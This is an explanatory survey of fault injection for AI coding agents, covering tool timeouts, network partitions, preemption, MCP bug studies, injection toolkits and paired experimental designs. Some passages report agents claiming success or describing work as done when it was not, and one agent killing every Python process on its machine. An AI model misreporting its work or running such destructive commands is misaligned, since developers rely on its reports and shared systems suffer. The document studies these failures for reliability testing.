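# Fault Injection and Failure Modes of AI Coding Agents in Production-Like Environments

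## What coding agents do and what can interrupt them

An AI coding agent is a large language model that works on software in a loop, issuing commands and file edits and reading the results. Developers give these agents bugs to fix and features to build, and often let them run without watching each step. An agent depends on ordinary computing infrastructure, where services time out, network connections drop, and schedulers reclaim machines in the middle of a job. Fault injection means deliberately causing such a disruption at a chosen point in a run to see what happens. Researchers use it to test whether agents still finish the work and whether their final reports are true, since the person who set the task may read little else.

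### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, assembles the instructions and history that go to the model, runs the tool calls in its output, and feeds back the results. A tool call is a request to take an action, such as running a shell command, opening a file or querying a service. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) uses "coding agent" only for agents whose tools can read and write files and execute programs. Tools for outside services, such as a bug tracker or a code-hosting site, commonly connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for giving agents new tools.

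*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) implements the cycle in 18 lines of Python. The program, Ark, asks the model for the next tool call, runs it, appends the call and its output to a record, and asks again. It stops when the model requests a "finish" action, or exits with an error when it reaches a cap on the number of rounds. Ark solved eight of ten small maintenance tasks. Commercial harnesses are far larger but run the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user.

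Models keep no memory between requests, so the harness resends the history each time. When the history nears the limit of what the model can take in, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which can lose details. A run's trajectory is the full record of its actions, results and messages. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) argues that a harness update can change an agent's tools, how it manages history and how its loop ends while the model stays the same. Any finding about how an agent handles a disruption therefore applies to a specific combination of model and harness.

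Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a program that crashes on empty input, run the tests, push a branch and open a pull request (a request that the project's maintainers merge the change). The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine with its own copy of the code. If nothing interrupts the run, the model reads the function that crashes, edits it to handle empty input, and runs the tests, which pass. It commits the change, pushes the branch to the code host (a service such as GitHub) and calls the host's tool for opening a pull request, which returns a link. The model reports that it has fixed the crash, that all tests pass and that the pull request is open, and the run ends.

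By the time a coding agent has opened a pull request, its work is stored in several places. The harness holds the history, the sandbox holds the edited files, and the code host holds the branch and pull request. The model's provider doesn't need to store any of it. A disruption can put incorrect information into the history, break a connection between two of these places, or destroy one of them. The model receives only the text the harness passes to it.

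### A tool fails

Harnesses put time limits on commands (in Codex, the model can set the limit through a parameter of the shell tool). If the test command hangs past its limit, the harness stops waiting and appends a timeout message to the history. The message shows that the command took too long, but not why. The sandbox may be short of memory, or the new edit may have turned the crash into an endless loop on empty input. A retry makes sense only in the first case, but the message is the same in both.

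Engineers would call the hung command a fault. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of the trouble. One system's failure is a fault for the systems that depend on it. The testing tool's failure is therefore a fault for the agent, whose own run may still succeed. In research on agents, "fault" means a disruption in a tool, a network or a machine, whether or not the run succeeds.

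A timeout is an explicit fault, which the agent can see in the tool's response. An implicit fault looks like a normal result. For example, the test tool might return a cached "all tests passed" from before the edit, with nothing in the text to mark it as old. Avižienis and colleagues drew much the same distinction between signaled and unsignaled failures. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of tool-using agents in general, calls the two kinds loud and quiet, and says that an agent can read a loud failure but must infer a quiet one. An agent could catch the stale test result only with evidence from somewhere else, for instance by running the program on empty input and checking what happens.

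Faults can also be classed as transient, if they clear on a retry, or persistent, if they do not. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) applies this distinction to agents that handle scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. It treats a brief timeout or a reset connection as recoverable and a suspended account as unrecoverable. The first error message often doesn't show which kind of fault has occurred. Avižienis and colleagues use recurrence as the test, which for an agent means trying again. If the sandbox's credentials for the code host have expired, every push will fail, and an agent that keeps retrying will reach its limit on rounds without succeeding. It would do better to stop and report that it could not push.

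### The network splits

In a network partition, two machines keep running but cannot reach each other. For example, the link between the sandbox and the code host might break while the model is pushing a finished, tested fix. The model eventually gets a connection error. It can confirm that the commit is still in the sandbox, but it cannot check the host. The branch may never have arrived, or the host may have stored it and only the confirmation was lost. The error can be the same in both cases.

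Pushing the same commit again would be safe here because the operation is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. Posting a comment is not idempotent, since a second attempt can leave two comments. Before retrying an operation like that, a careful agent checks the target system to see whether the first attempt took effect, which is called reconciliation. During a partition, this check depends on the same broken link. If the link stays down, the agent can accurately report in its final message only that the outcome of the push is unknown.

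Codex can also lose its connection to the model, which it reaches through web requests. While those requests fail, the model receives no input and produces no output, so only the harness can act, by retrying or ending the run. Once the connection returns, the model continues from the history, which doesn't show the interruption unless the harness records it.

When an operator runs many agents, a controller that loses contact with one worker may assign its task to another while the first is still running. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes such a worker, which is working properly but has not been notified that its task was reassigned. The remedy is to change a number each time the task is reassigned and have the target reject writes carrying an old number. Without that check, two agents could push competing fixes for the same crash to the same branch.

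### The machine goes away

Preemption occurs when a scheduler, the software that allots computing capacity, removes a machine or process while work is under way. It might happen just after the tests pass and before the push. Unlike a network partition, which leaves the agent running with a connection error to read, preemption ends the agent's process, so no model request can report the interruption at that moment. Recovery depends on what a replacement starts with.

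Ark, Valente's program, holds its history in main memory and does not save it between runs, so a restarted Ark begins the task from scratch. This wastes time but does little harm here, since none of the work had left the sandbox. Other harnesses save more. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building programs on the loop inside its Claude Code agent, writes each session to local disk and can copy it to outside storage, from which another machine can resume. When the host is exiting, the SDK can also notify the program that started the agent.

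Resuming a session restores the conversation but not the sandbox. If the disk was lost with the machine, the history still records an edit and a passing test run, but the fresh copy of the code crashes on empty input. Nothing in the history prompts the model to check the code again, so it could push a branch without the fix and report the job done.

If a worker is preempted after it opens a pull request but before the harness records it, the opposite mismatch occurs, and the pull request exists but is missing from the history. In Jarmak's design for this case, the worker saves its intended operation and an identifier for it before acting. A replacement worker can then retry with the same identifier, provided the outside system returns the earlier result or offers a way to check for it.

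### What counts as success

All these runs end when the model writes its closing message. *Agentic Much?* (2026) likewise describes coding agents as ending the loop by notifying the user when they believe they have completed the task. A harness can add its own checks at that point, as Ark does for the final patch, but the basic loop does not require any evidence that the message is correct.

Researchers therefore use an oracle, an independent check of what really happened. In Gupta's travel tasks, a program looks up the reservation and tests whether its status is "confirmed" and the passenger is correct, regardless of what the agent has written. For the crash on empty input, an oracle could run a hidden test that feeds the program an empty file, then query the code host for a pull request containing the right commit.

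An agent's report can be untrue in two ways. False success is a report that the task is complete when an oracle shows that it is not. In one set of trials that Jarmak cites, a model submitted work every time and an outside check accepted 44% of it. An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's own trajectory shows it did not do. If the test command timed out and the agent writes that all tests pass, that is an overclaim, even if the fix is perfect and the tests would have passed. If the tool returned a stale "all tests passed" while the crash remains and the hidden test still fails, the agent's report is a false success but not an overclaim, because it agrees with the trajectory. Telling the two apart requires both the trajectory and the oracle.

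The phrase "fault injection" also covers two different experiments on agents. In one, researchers break the agent's own tools and see whether it can still finish an unrelated task. In the other, they break a running service and ask the agent to find and repair the damage, usually with its own tools working. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish fault tolerance, in which a system avoids failing despite a fault, from maintenance, in which an outside agent makes the repair. Fixing the crash on empty input is maintenance, while coping with the hung test command requires tolerance. Skill at maintenance is weak evidence of skill at tolerance. A real outage can require both at once, for example when the agent must repair a database that also stores the monitoring data it needs for the diagnosis.

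### Where fault injection comes from

Engineers were injecting faults into hardware through probes on its electrical contacts in the 1950s, according to Wikipedia's *Fault injection*, and work on injecting faults through software began in the late 1980s. Builders of fault-tolerant computers had a particular need for the technique because backup mechanisms run only when something breaks. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) treats faults as the proper test inputs for such mechanisms, and describes an experiment by the faults it injects, the workload that activates them, the readings it collects and the measures it derives. Netflix later used fault injection on live systems. Its Chaos Monkey service randomly shuts down virtual machines that run the company's production services, during working hours so that engineers can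 respond. Later exercises simulated the loss of a whole cloud region. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017), written by Netflix engineers, named the practice and defined it as experimenting on a distributed system to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions in production. It proposes choosing a measure of normal operation (at Netflix, the number of video streams that customers start each second), making a service fail for one group of users but not for another, and checking whether the measure differs between the groups.

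### Kinds of evidence

*Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) compares fault injection with measurement of systems in ordinary use. Injection provides information about the faults the experimenter chose to imitate, but it cannot provide the average time between failures. Field measurement captures naturally occurring faults, but these are infrequent, and conditions vary so much between sites that the statistics can be unreliable. Research on coding agents is largely divided between the same two approaches.

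Bug reports and accounts from infrastructure teams can show which disruptions agents meet in practice, but they are a poor guide to how often these occur, because people seldom report runs that went well. Controlled fault experiments show what an agent does when something specific breaks by comparing runs with and without the fault. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), which studies faults in messages between agents, explains that experiments are needed because many of these faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to study in a live deployment. Many fault experiments test tool-calling agents on tasks such as booking travel, so applying their results to coding agents requires a further inference.

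Benchmarks that check an agent's report against an oracle measure how often it falsely claims success, including in runs without injected faults. Records of real development sessions show which failures developers run into, but usually lack a matched comparison. Incident reports show that a certain kind of damage is possible and how bad it got, but they exist only because something went wrong. Tests of detectors measure whether a person or program can tell a failed run from a good one from the run's record alone.

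## Which disruptions occur: bug reports and infrastructure accounts

Many of the tools that agents reach through MCP are open-source programs, and the people who run them report faults in public GitHub threads. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, sorted tens of thousands of these threads to find out which faults are common, so they could inject a realistic mix into tool-calling agents. Users also file public bug reports about coding agents. Bug reports contain little about preemption, though, and the better evidence on it comes from engineers who run agents in bulk or for many hours at a time.

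### Faults in MCP servers

An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to agents. In September 2025 Iannillo and colleagues took 1,774 active server repositories from two public catalogues and downloaded up to 200 recent issues and pull requests per repository. They combined each issue with its comments and related code changes into one thread. After they filtered by keyword and removed duplicates, build problems and non-English text, 57,240 threads remained.

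GPT-4o then labelled each thread for the kind of failure and how long it lasted. Two researchers labelled 117 threads by hand as a check. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 for the kind of failure and 0.80 for its duration (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). About three quarters of the threads (42,411) did not describe a failure, and roughly 1,000 were unclear about either the kind of failure or its duration. The other 13,824 make up the fault profile.

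| Fault | What comes back to the agent | Reports | Share | Of which persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | An error message in place of a result | 9,841 | 71.2% | 92% |
| Incorrect output | A well-formed result with wrong content | 1,889 | 13.7% | 92% |
| Silent drop | Nothing | 1,134 | 8.2% | 85% |
| Invalid output | A result of the wrong type or format | 559 | 4.0% | 91% |
| Delayed response | A result, but late | 209 | 1.5% | 75% |
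| Minor mistake | A well-formed result with a small error | 192 | 1.4% | 92% |

Seven in ten reports therefore concern explicit faults. About 15% concern implicit faults, which are incorrect output or minor mistakes. An invalid output is easier to catch because a harness can check the format before it passes the result on. If the harness sets a time limit, a silent drop becomes a timeout message. Otherwise, the agent keeps waiting.

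By duration, 91.3% of the reported faults were persistent (the paper calls them permanent). Another 8.0% were intermittent, coming and going in bursts, and only 104 reports, or 0.75%, described a transient fault. If live use had the same mix of faults, retrying would almost never help an agent.

The mix of faults in GitHub bug reports probably differs from the mix that agents encounter. Suppose that, in a million tool calls, 10,000 hit a brief timeout and 1,000 hit a persistent error. The next attempt gets past the timeout, so perhaps one affected user in 10,000 reports it, while one in 100 reports the persistent error. GitHub then receives one report of a timeout and ten of persistent errors. In this invented case, 91% of the reports describe persistent errors, although 91% of the faults were brief timeouts. To convert shares of reports into failure rates, a researcher would need the number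 of calls that succeeded and the chance that a user reports each kind of fault, and GitHub records neither.

Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge the bias and call the profile a stress profile rather than a set of operational failure rates. They defend it by citing a study of 520 software faults from 18 NASA missions, 61.4% of which reappear reliably under the same conditions. That is also a majority, but well below 91%. The difference is consistent with GitHub users seldom reporting problems that have gone away.

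The labels are approximate. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, tested nine language models on the simpler task of telling bug reports from questions and feature requests, and no model got more than 77% of 40 hand-labelled issues right. Most of the bugs in their own sample, from 279 repositories that use the Python version of MCP, were ordinary software problems. Only 407 of the 3,282 bug reports concerned MCP functions.

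Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) labelled faults by hand in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*. They started from the same 1,774 repositories, kept 473 with an established group of contributors, and confirmed 833 faults that occurred while a server was running. In one recurring fault, a server accepts a configuration setting but ignores it, so the tool runs with a default value instead. They also asked 55 developers which of their 27 subcategories of fault they had met. The developers had met 20 on average, and at least one developer had met each subcategory. Because the developers worked on the same repositories, the survey is better evidence that these faults are familiar than that the list is complete. The study excluded faults in deployment infrastructure and on the agent's side of the connection, so it would not normally include a network outage.

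### Bugs in three coding agents

A coding agent's shell and file tools usually belong to its harness, not to an MCP server. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about these tools from 3,864 bug reports closed by 12 December 2025 in the public repositories of Anthropic's Claude Code (2,343 reports), OpenAI's Codex (1,192) and Google's Gemini CLI (329). The researchers removed duplicates and reports that turned out not to be defects, then recorded each bug's type, root cause, symptom and location. They inferred the location from the report and its discussion and did not reproduce the bugs.

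The largest group, 37.6%, arose where the harness checks the model's tool calls and routes them to the right tool. Another 25.0% arose where the harness runs commands and monitors them. Only 6.4% arose in the part that communicates with the model and handles its planning. By root cause, errors at the boundary with other services account for 21.4%, including requests a service rejected because of their structure (8.4%), missing or expired credentials (6.3%) and trouble with networks, proxies and VPNs (2.7%). Faulty configuration and setup account for 15.9%, and the model's own behavior, such as ignoring an instruction, for only 10.0%.

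Most of these are defects in the harness or its setup, and would still be there on a perfect network. The symptoms give a better idea of how many reports concern disruptions of the kind that researchers inject:

| Symptom | Reports |
|---|---|
| A command hangs or times out | 216 |
| A connection to a service stalls or times out | 124 |
| The user hits a rate limit or quota | 90 |
| Execution stops partway through | 37 |
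| The chosen model is overloaded or unavailable | 20 |

Together these come to 487 reports, or about one in eight. A further 403 describe an error code from a remote service, which might mean an outage or a bad request from the harness. Counting all of those would raise the share to 23%. Another 224 reports concern sessions that the harness failed to save, restore or keep consistent, and in 71 of them the agent lost its state unexpectedly.

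In 45 reports (1.2%), the user complained that the tool had described actions as done when they were not, which is close to an overclaim. In another 151 (3.9%), a status message did not match the outcome. These counts are a poor guide to how often agents misreport their work, because a user who believes a false report has no reason to file a bug. Zhang and colleagues suspect a related bias, in which developers report failures that stop them working but tolerate or correct weak output from the model. They also observed that many failures users blamed on the tool began with a hidden error or missing feedback from an earlier command. In those cases the original fault was implicit and came to light only through its consequences.

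The counts cannot be used to rank the three products either. Closed reports with a bug label made up 49% of all issues in Codex's repository, 24% in Claude Code's and 8% in Gemini CLI's. Differences that large probably reflect how maintainers label and close issues more than how the programs behave.

### Preempted training jobs

None of these studies has a category for preemption, which mostly affects organisations that run agents on shared clusters. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox system of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task in a sandbox (one attempt is called a rollout), a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model accordingly. A single unit of the system, with about 160 machines, starts around 3 million sandboxes a day.

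DeepSeek's cluster routinely preempts training jobs to use its GPUs more fully. In the older design, the agent loop ran inside the training job while the sandbox ran elsewhere, so preemption destroyed the loop but left the sandbox intact, sometimes after a rollout had made substantial progress. When the job returned, the training software restored an earlier state of the rollout, which could be behind the state of the sandbox. To bring the two back in sync, the system went back through a log of commands it had kept. If a command had already finished, the system returned the recorded result instead of running it again, since some commands are not idempotent.

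Starting with DeepSeek-V4.1, the company moved the agent loop out of the training job. The harness and its tools now run in one sandbox, which a separate container manages. The sandbox and container hold the complete state of the rollout and run on machines that the GPU scheduler does not reclaim. If the training job loses its GPUs, the loop has no model to call, but nothing in the rollout is lost, and the returning job reconnects and continues without rebuilding anything from a log. Idle sandboxes occupy memory while training is suspended, so the system pauses them until the next request arrives.

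Huang and colleagues did not measure this part of DSec. Their account is good evidence that preemption caused enough trouble to justify a redesign, but it does not show how many rollouts the old design lost or how much time the new one saves.

The same account includes disruptions that the agents caused accidentally. One agent searched for text in every file on its system, starting from the root directory. The search read a special file that exposes the operating system's internal state, which triggered a bug that crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. Another agent ran a command that prints the same word forever, and the sandbox's logging service stored tens of gigabytes of the output. Outages of shared services caused a less obvious problem. If a server that supplies software packages goes down, agents fail tasks for reasons unrelated to their ability, which makes the scores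 used for training or evaluation wrong.

### Runs that last hours or days

Interruptions were a practical obstacle in *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), which gave coding agents the repositories of published machine-learning papers, with the papers' own methods removed, and asked the agents to devise and test something better. Runs lasted 12 to 24 hours. The paper says runs this long inevitably encounter rate limits, network failures and machine crashes, or reach their spending limit partway through a task.

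When a crash interrupted a tool call, the saved history ended with a request that had no result. The researchers' harness deleted such calls before restarting to avoid confusing the model, even though the interrupted command might already have changed files. Claude Code's function for resuming a session did not work reliably during the study, so the researchers pasted a shortened transcript into a new session. After Codex's retries failed, it sometimes started a fresh conversation without exiting or reporting an error, and the agent lost everything it had learned about the task. The researchers began watching for a failed turn followed by a conversation with a new identifier, and stopped the program when this happened. They also raised Codex's retry limit to 30, with waits of up to an hour.

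Some of the agents' own background jobs failed without any message. In one run, Claude Code started a training job whose log file stopped growing at 12:57. Between 20:46 and 22:13, the agent checked the file at least six times and found the same timestamp and size. It noted that the timestamp was stuck, but guessed that the output was buffered and kept waiting for a job that had crashed. An agent in another run made the opposite mistake, cancelling three jobs after 52 minutes because their logs were empty. Claude Code also once tried to remove duplicate processes by killing every Python process on the machine, including its own.

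Garikaparthi and colleagues report one failure rate with a proper denominator, the total number of tool calls. Across 15 runs of an agent built on GPT-5, 84.9% of calls finished without an error. The remaining 15% includes both faults in the environment and mistakes in the agent's own commands and code, so it cannot be used as the rate of disruptions, which is still missing.

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, used Codex to play puzzle games whose rules the agent had to work out, partly by writing and running programs. The task is quite different from software maintenance, but developers use the same harness. Codex sometimes exited because of a runtime or service error, and sometimes kept running but stopped doing anything observable. A supervisor program therefore restarted the agent after an unexpected exit or more than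 30 minutes without activity, up to ten times per game. The game and the agent's files survived a restart but the conversation did not, so the new process had to use the files to work out where it had left off.

The median game took 4 hours 26 minutes and the longest took 53 hours 8 minutes. Longer games are more likely to be interrupted. If interruptions occurred at random, once every 100 hours on average, a median-length game would have about a 4% chance of being interrupted and the longest game about a 41% chance. The agent also tends to be struggling in the long games. Rodionov points out that rerunning only the interrupted games would therefore replace a disproportionate number of poor results and raise the average score. When the host machine rebooted during one set of 25 games, Rodionov discarded the whole set, including the finished games, and started again.

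## How faults are injected and outcomes checked

A spontaneous crash is more likely to hit a long run than a short one, as in Rodionov's puzzle games, and nobody can say how the interrupted run would otherwise have ended. Experimenters who inject the fault can choose when it happens and then run the same task again without it. They must also choose which layer of software to inject it into. Several layers separate the model from the physical network, and the layers above the fault may pass it on to the model, retry the failed operation or hide the fault.

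### The model's replies

Faults can be injected at the highest level, the link between the harness and the model. AgentChaos, an open-source Python toolkit, alters the model provider's reply before it reaches the harness. Its project page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, lists 65 ready-made fault settings.

Many agent programs call their models through the same Python library, httpx. AgentChaos replaces the library's sending function while the program runs, without changes to the agent's code. It can then alter the provider's response before the agent reads it. For each call, it logs the original response, the altered one, the timing and whether it applied a fault.

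Forty-eight settings each combine one of six fault types, one of two targets and one of four schedules. The types are a server error, a timeout, an empty reply, a reply cut off at 30% of its length, garbled characters, and the wrong format (such as a web page in place of structured data). The target is either the text of the reply or the tool calls in it. A fault can occur once, on every call, on each call with a 30% chance, or on the first three calls only. Eight more settings imitate specific incidents, such as a cache that replays the previous reply, and nine vary when the fault occurs during the run.

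The project tested five agent systems. Four of them split work between roles, such as a planner and a coder, and solved short programming problems, exam questions and math problems. The table gives the percentage points they lost on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, averaged over fault settings.

| Model | EvoMAC | AutoGen | MAD | MapCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5 | 19.4 | 24.2 | 48.6 |
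| GPT-5.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 | 18.3 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.9 | 15.4 | 17.7 | 46.5 |
| Seed-1.8 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 19.1 | 46.8 |

AgentChaos concludes that an agent's architecture determines its robustness, and that the systems rank in the same order under every model. Its figures support only part of this. MapCoder, a pipeline in which a planner hands its work to a coder and then a debugger, loses 24 to 27 points more than the next-worst system with every model. The ranking of the other three depends on the model. EvoMAC is the most robust of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the least robust with the other three models. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also found pipelines weaker, with designs that loop back over their work absorbing more than 40% of the faults that made linear workflows collapse.

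Truncated replies did the most harm, and empty replies also did more than server errors and timeouts. The developers explain that agent software detects an error or a timeout and sends the request again. A truncated reply looks like an ordinary one. If MapCoder's planner returns only the first 30% of a plan, the coder receives readable text and writes a program for part of the problem, and nothing triggers a retry. A single early fault cut a pipeline's pass rate by up to 84 points. Garbled characters lowered it by less than 7 points, although AgentChaos's documentation describes faults of this kind as the most dangerous in practice. A model can probably read past some garbled characters but cannot recover the missing part of a plan.

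Persistent faults on every call removed the advantage of the sturdier designs, and some combinations of faults cost MapCoder as much as 86 points.

The fifth system, Mini-SE, most resembles the coding agents people use. It is a single agent with tools, and the project ran it on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software repositories. Its score fell by only 0.87 points, possibly because an agent that works in a loop gets many chances to redo a bad step. But the score cannot fall by more than the share of tasks the agent solves in clean runs, so a small drop on a hard benchmark is weak evidence of robustness.

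Models sometimes return empty replies in real coding tools. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) found 12 cases in bug reports about agent software. In Google's Gemini CLI, empty replies often followed a tool call that loaded many files into the history. The harness retried, then told the user that the model had failed to respond. CrewAI and LangChain, two libraries for building agents, usually crashed instead.

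Injection at this layer leaves the sandbox, the tools and the outside services working, so it cannot produce a half-finished push or a lost file. It can also imitate some faults poorly. In the sample log on AgentChaos's package page, the provider answers the request normally, and the injected server error reaches the agent as the text of the reply. A real server error arrives as a status code, and many programs automatically retry the request before the agent's code sees any reply. The injected error instead tests whether the agent notices the text.

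### Tool calls and MCP connections

Researchers also inject faults at the tool call, the layer below the model's replies. They usually do this with a proxy, a small program that relays messages between the harness and its tools. Gupta's ReliabilityBench, *AgentCheck* (2026) and Iannillo and colleagues' MCP-Injector all inject faults at this layer. The model sees text that a failing tool could have returned.

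The proxy can forward a call and change the result, or answer without forwarding it. MCP-Injector does the latter for errors and silent drops, so these faults have no side effects. For example, if a proxy returns an error instead of forwarding a push, the branch is certainly missing from the code host and a retry is safe. After a real timeout, the branch may have reached the host. To reproduce that ambiguity, the proxy would have to forward the push and then discard the confirmation.

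A proxy that changes one result also leaves the service's data correct, so an agent can catch the fault by querying the service another way. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) puts faults inside the service itself, testing agents that answer questions by querying local web servers. For example, a faulty server might ignore the last filter in every query. Each reply is well formed and indicates success, and the fault affects every call in the run. In the harshest variant, the wrong data is consistent across the whole server, so no further query to it could expose the fault.

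*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) varied how 13 open models received a tool failure, while keeping the failure and the advice about it the same. When the harness replaced the failed call in the history with a note, Llama models often stopped working on the task. When it kept the failed call and added the same note as a new user message, they did not. The result of injecting a fault at the tool level therefore depends on how the harness presents the error.

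### The sandbox

An experimenter can also break the agent's workspace by making a folder read-only, filling the disk or removing a package. ImpasseBench (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*) does this to bug-repair tasks that are otherwise solvable. No proxy is involved, so a write to a protected folder fails in the same way from the editor, the shell and the test runner, with the operating system's own message. An agent that looks for another explanation finds consistent evidence.

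The method suits obstacles that stay in place, but it cannot simulate a slow service or a lost confirmation. It also works only if the task needs whatever the experimenter has broken, so Chen and colleagues could use a missing package in only 33 of their 102 tasks.

### Processes, machines and networks

Killing the agent's process reproduces a preemption. The replacement process has only what the harness saved, so the timing of the kill matters. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, kills the process at set points, including just before an action takes effect in the target system and just after it takes effect but before the agent's log records it. Xu warns that a kill is not equivalent to a power cut, because the operating system survives a kill and can finish writing data held in memory, which a power cut would destroy.

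At the lowest level, the experimenter delays or drops network packets, cuts a link or freezes a machine. These faults are real, but their effects on the agent are hard to predict because the network software tries to repair the damage. *When Messages Go Wrong* reports 3,600 trials of low-level faults between cooperating agents. In 36% of them, no symptom reached the receiving agent. A fixed delay produced a late message in 58% of trials and a timeout in 42%. Duplicated packets never produced duplicated messages, but retries by the software always did. Corrupted packets mostly had no visible effect, as expected, because networks use checksums to detect damaged packets and then resend them. To give the agent a well-formed but false result, like the stale "all tests passed," the experimenter has to insert it at a higher level.

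### The settings of an injection

Six settings define an injection at any of these layers:

| Setting | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The kind of disruption | A timeout |
| Target | The call or component it strikes | The push to the code host |
| Position | The point in the run | The first push after the tests pass |
| Persistence | How long the fault lasts | One attempt |
| Rate | The chance that it strikes an eligible call | 2% |
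| Random seed | The starting number for the injector's random choices | 7 |

Where a fault occurs can matter as much as its type. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, two of the team structures kept 35% to 76% of their success on web-administration tasks when a tool's result went missing midway, because the agents could query the page again. They completed none of the tasks when the final handoff between agents went missing, because by then no agent was still making queries.

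MCP-Injector's random choices depend on the seed and on the sequence of tool calls, so a fixed seed guarantees the same faults only if the agent repeats the same calls. If the agent takes an extra step on its second run, a fault that hit its test command on the first run might instead hit a harmless file listing.

The experimenter must also choose which fault types to include. A team that designs a defense and its test faults together may tune one to the other. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement* used six fault types while designing its method and wrote five more only after freezing it.

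### What retries can and cannot fix

How much a retry helps depends on how often faults occur and how long they last. If each call fails independently with probability 0.02, a run of 50 calls has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of hitting at least one fault.

Now let the harness retry each failed call twice. If the three attempts fail independently, a call stays failed with probability 0.02^3, or 8 in a million. Over 50 calls, the chance that any call stays failed is about 0.04%. Retries do nothing against a persistent fault, because all three attempts fail together. Even a small share of persistent faults therefore dominates what is left:

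| Faults that are persistent | Runs that meet a fault | Runs with a call that stays failed after two retries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0.04% |
| One in ten | 64% | 9.5% |
| All | 64% | 64% |

It is optimistic to assume that attempts fail independently. If a service goes down for 30 seconds and the harness retries after one second and again after two, all three attempts fall within the same outage. Longer waits help, which is why Garikaparthi and colleagues let Codex wait up to an hour between attempts. The calculation also ignores side effects. Woo and colleagues note that an action that timed out may still have taken effect, so a retry can duplicate it.

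Data on real failure rates are scarce, but one study measured failures in the link to the model. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), which compares ways of presenting tools to agents, logged 35 provider or transport failures in 7,524 calls. That is about 0.5% per call, or a 21% chance of at least one failure in 50 calls. AgentChaos's intermittent setting of 30% is about 60 times higher. At that rate, about three in four 50-call runs would include a call that still failed after two independent retries. High rates make effects easier to measure with few runs, but the size of the resulting drop in performance does not predict the drop in ordinary use.

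### Clean and faulted pairs

Agents fail many tasks even when nothing breaks, so a failed run after a fault doesn't by itself show that the fault caused the failure. Most of these studies use a paired design, running each task once without the fault and once with it, using the same model and harness.

Clean runs should also go through the injection software, in case the software itself changes the results. Iannillo and colleagues ran every task without their proxy, with the proxy passing everything through unchanged, and with the proxy injecting faults. Combining these three conditions with two models, three harnesses, 25 tasks and three seeds gave 1,350 runs. They found no significant difference between running without the proxy and running with it passing everything through unchanged.

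Pairing also permits a fairer measure. *When Messages Go Wrong* measures the share of faulted runs that failed, counting only those whose clean partner succeeded. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks without faults and 10 of the same 40 with them. Its pass rate falls by 30 points, but it fails 75% of the tasks it could otherwise do. The second number makes it possible to compare an agent tested on easy tasks with one tested on hard tasks.

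Pairing runs does not remove randomness, because a model can take a different path each time. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) added a one-second delay to a single model call in ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. Runs with the delay took longer by a mean of 48 seconds and a median of 14. Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret this as the delay cascading through later steps. But a delay does not change the text the agents read, and the gap between mean and median suggests a few very slow runs. Ordinary variation between runs could account for much of the slowdown, and comparing two sets of clean runs would show how much.

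Other researchers remove the randomness. Woo and colleagues used software that returns identical output for identical input, so that two ways of delivering an error start from the same history. Xu recorded 96 model replies and replayed them in every trial. Any difference between Xu's trials then comes from the fault and the recovery software, but the model cannot react to the fault.

Unplanned faults can also spoil a paired comparison. When a real provider failure interrupted one, *Callability Is Not Operability* logged the failure and resumed the comparison instead of filling in a result.

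### The same cause for different interfaces

Comparisons between interfaces need more care. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti et al., 2026) studied agents that configure computer networks, which differs from coding but raises the same problem. Some agents typed raw shell commands, while others used an interface that accepts a request for a whole service and either applies it completely or undoes it.

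Making each interface's operations fail 2% of the time would not test the agents equally, because they can take different numbers of steps. On one task the shell agent used 40 steps and the other agent used three, so the shell agent would meet a fault in 55% of runs and the other in 6%. Bracciale and colleagues also object that an operation on the higher-level interface already includes its own checks and recovery, so a fault defined at that level has those protections built in.

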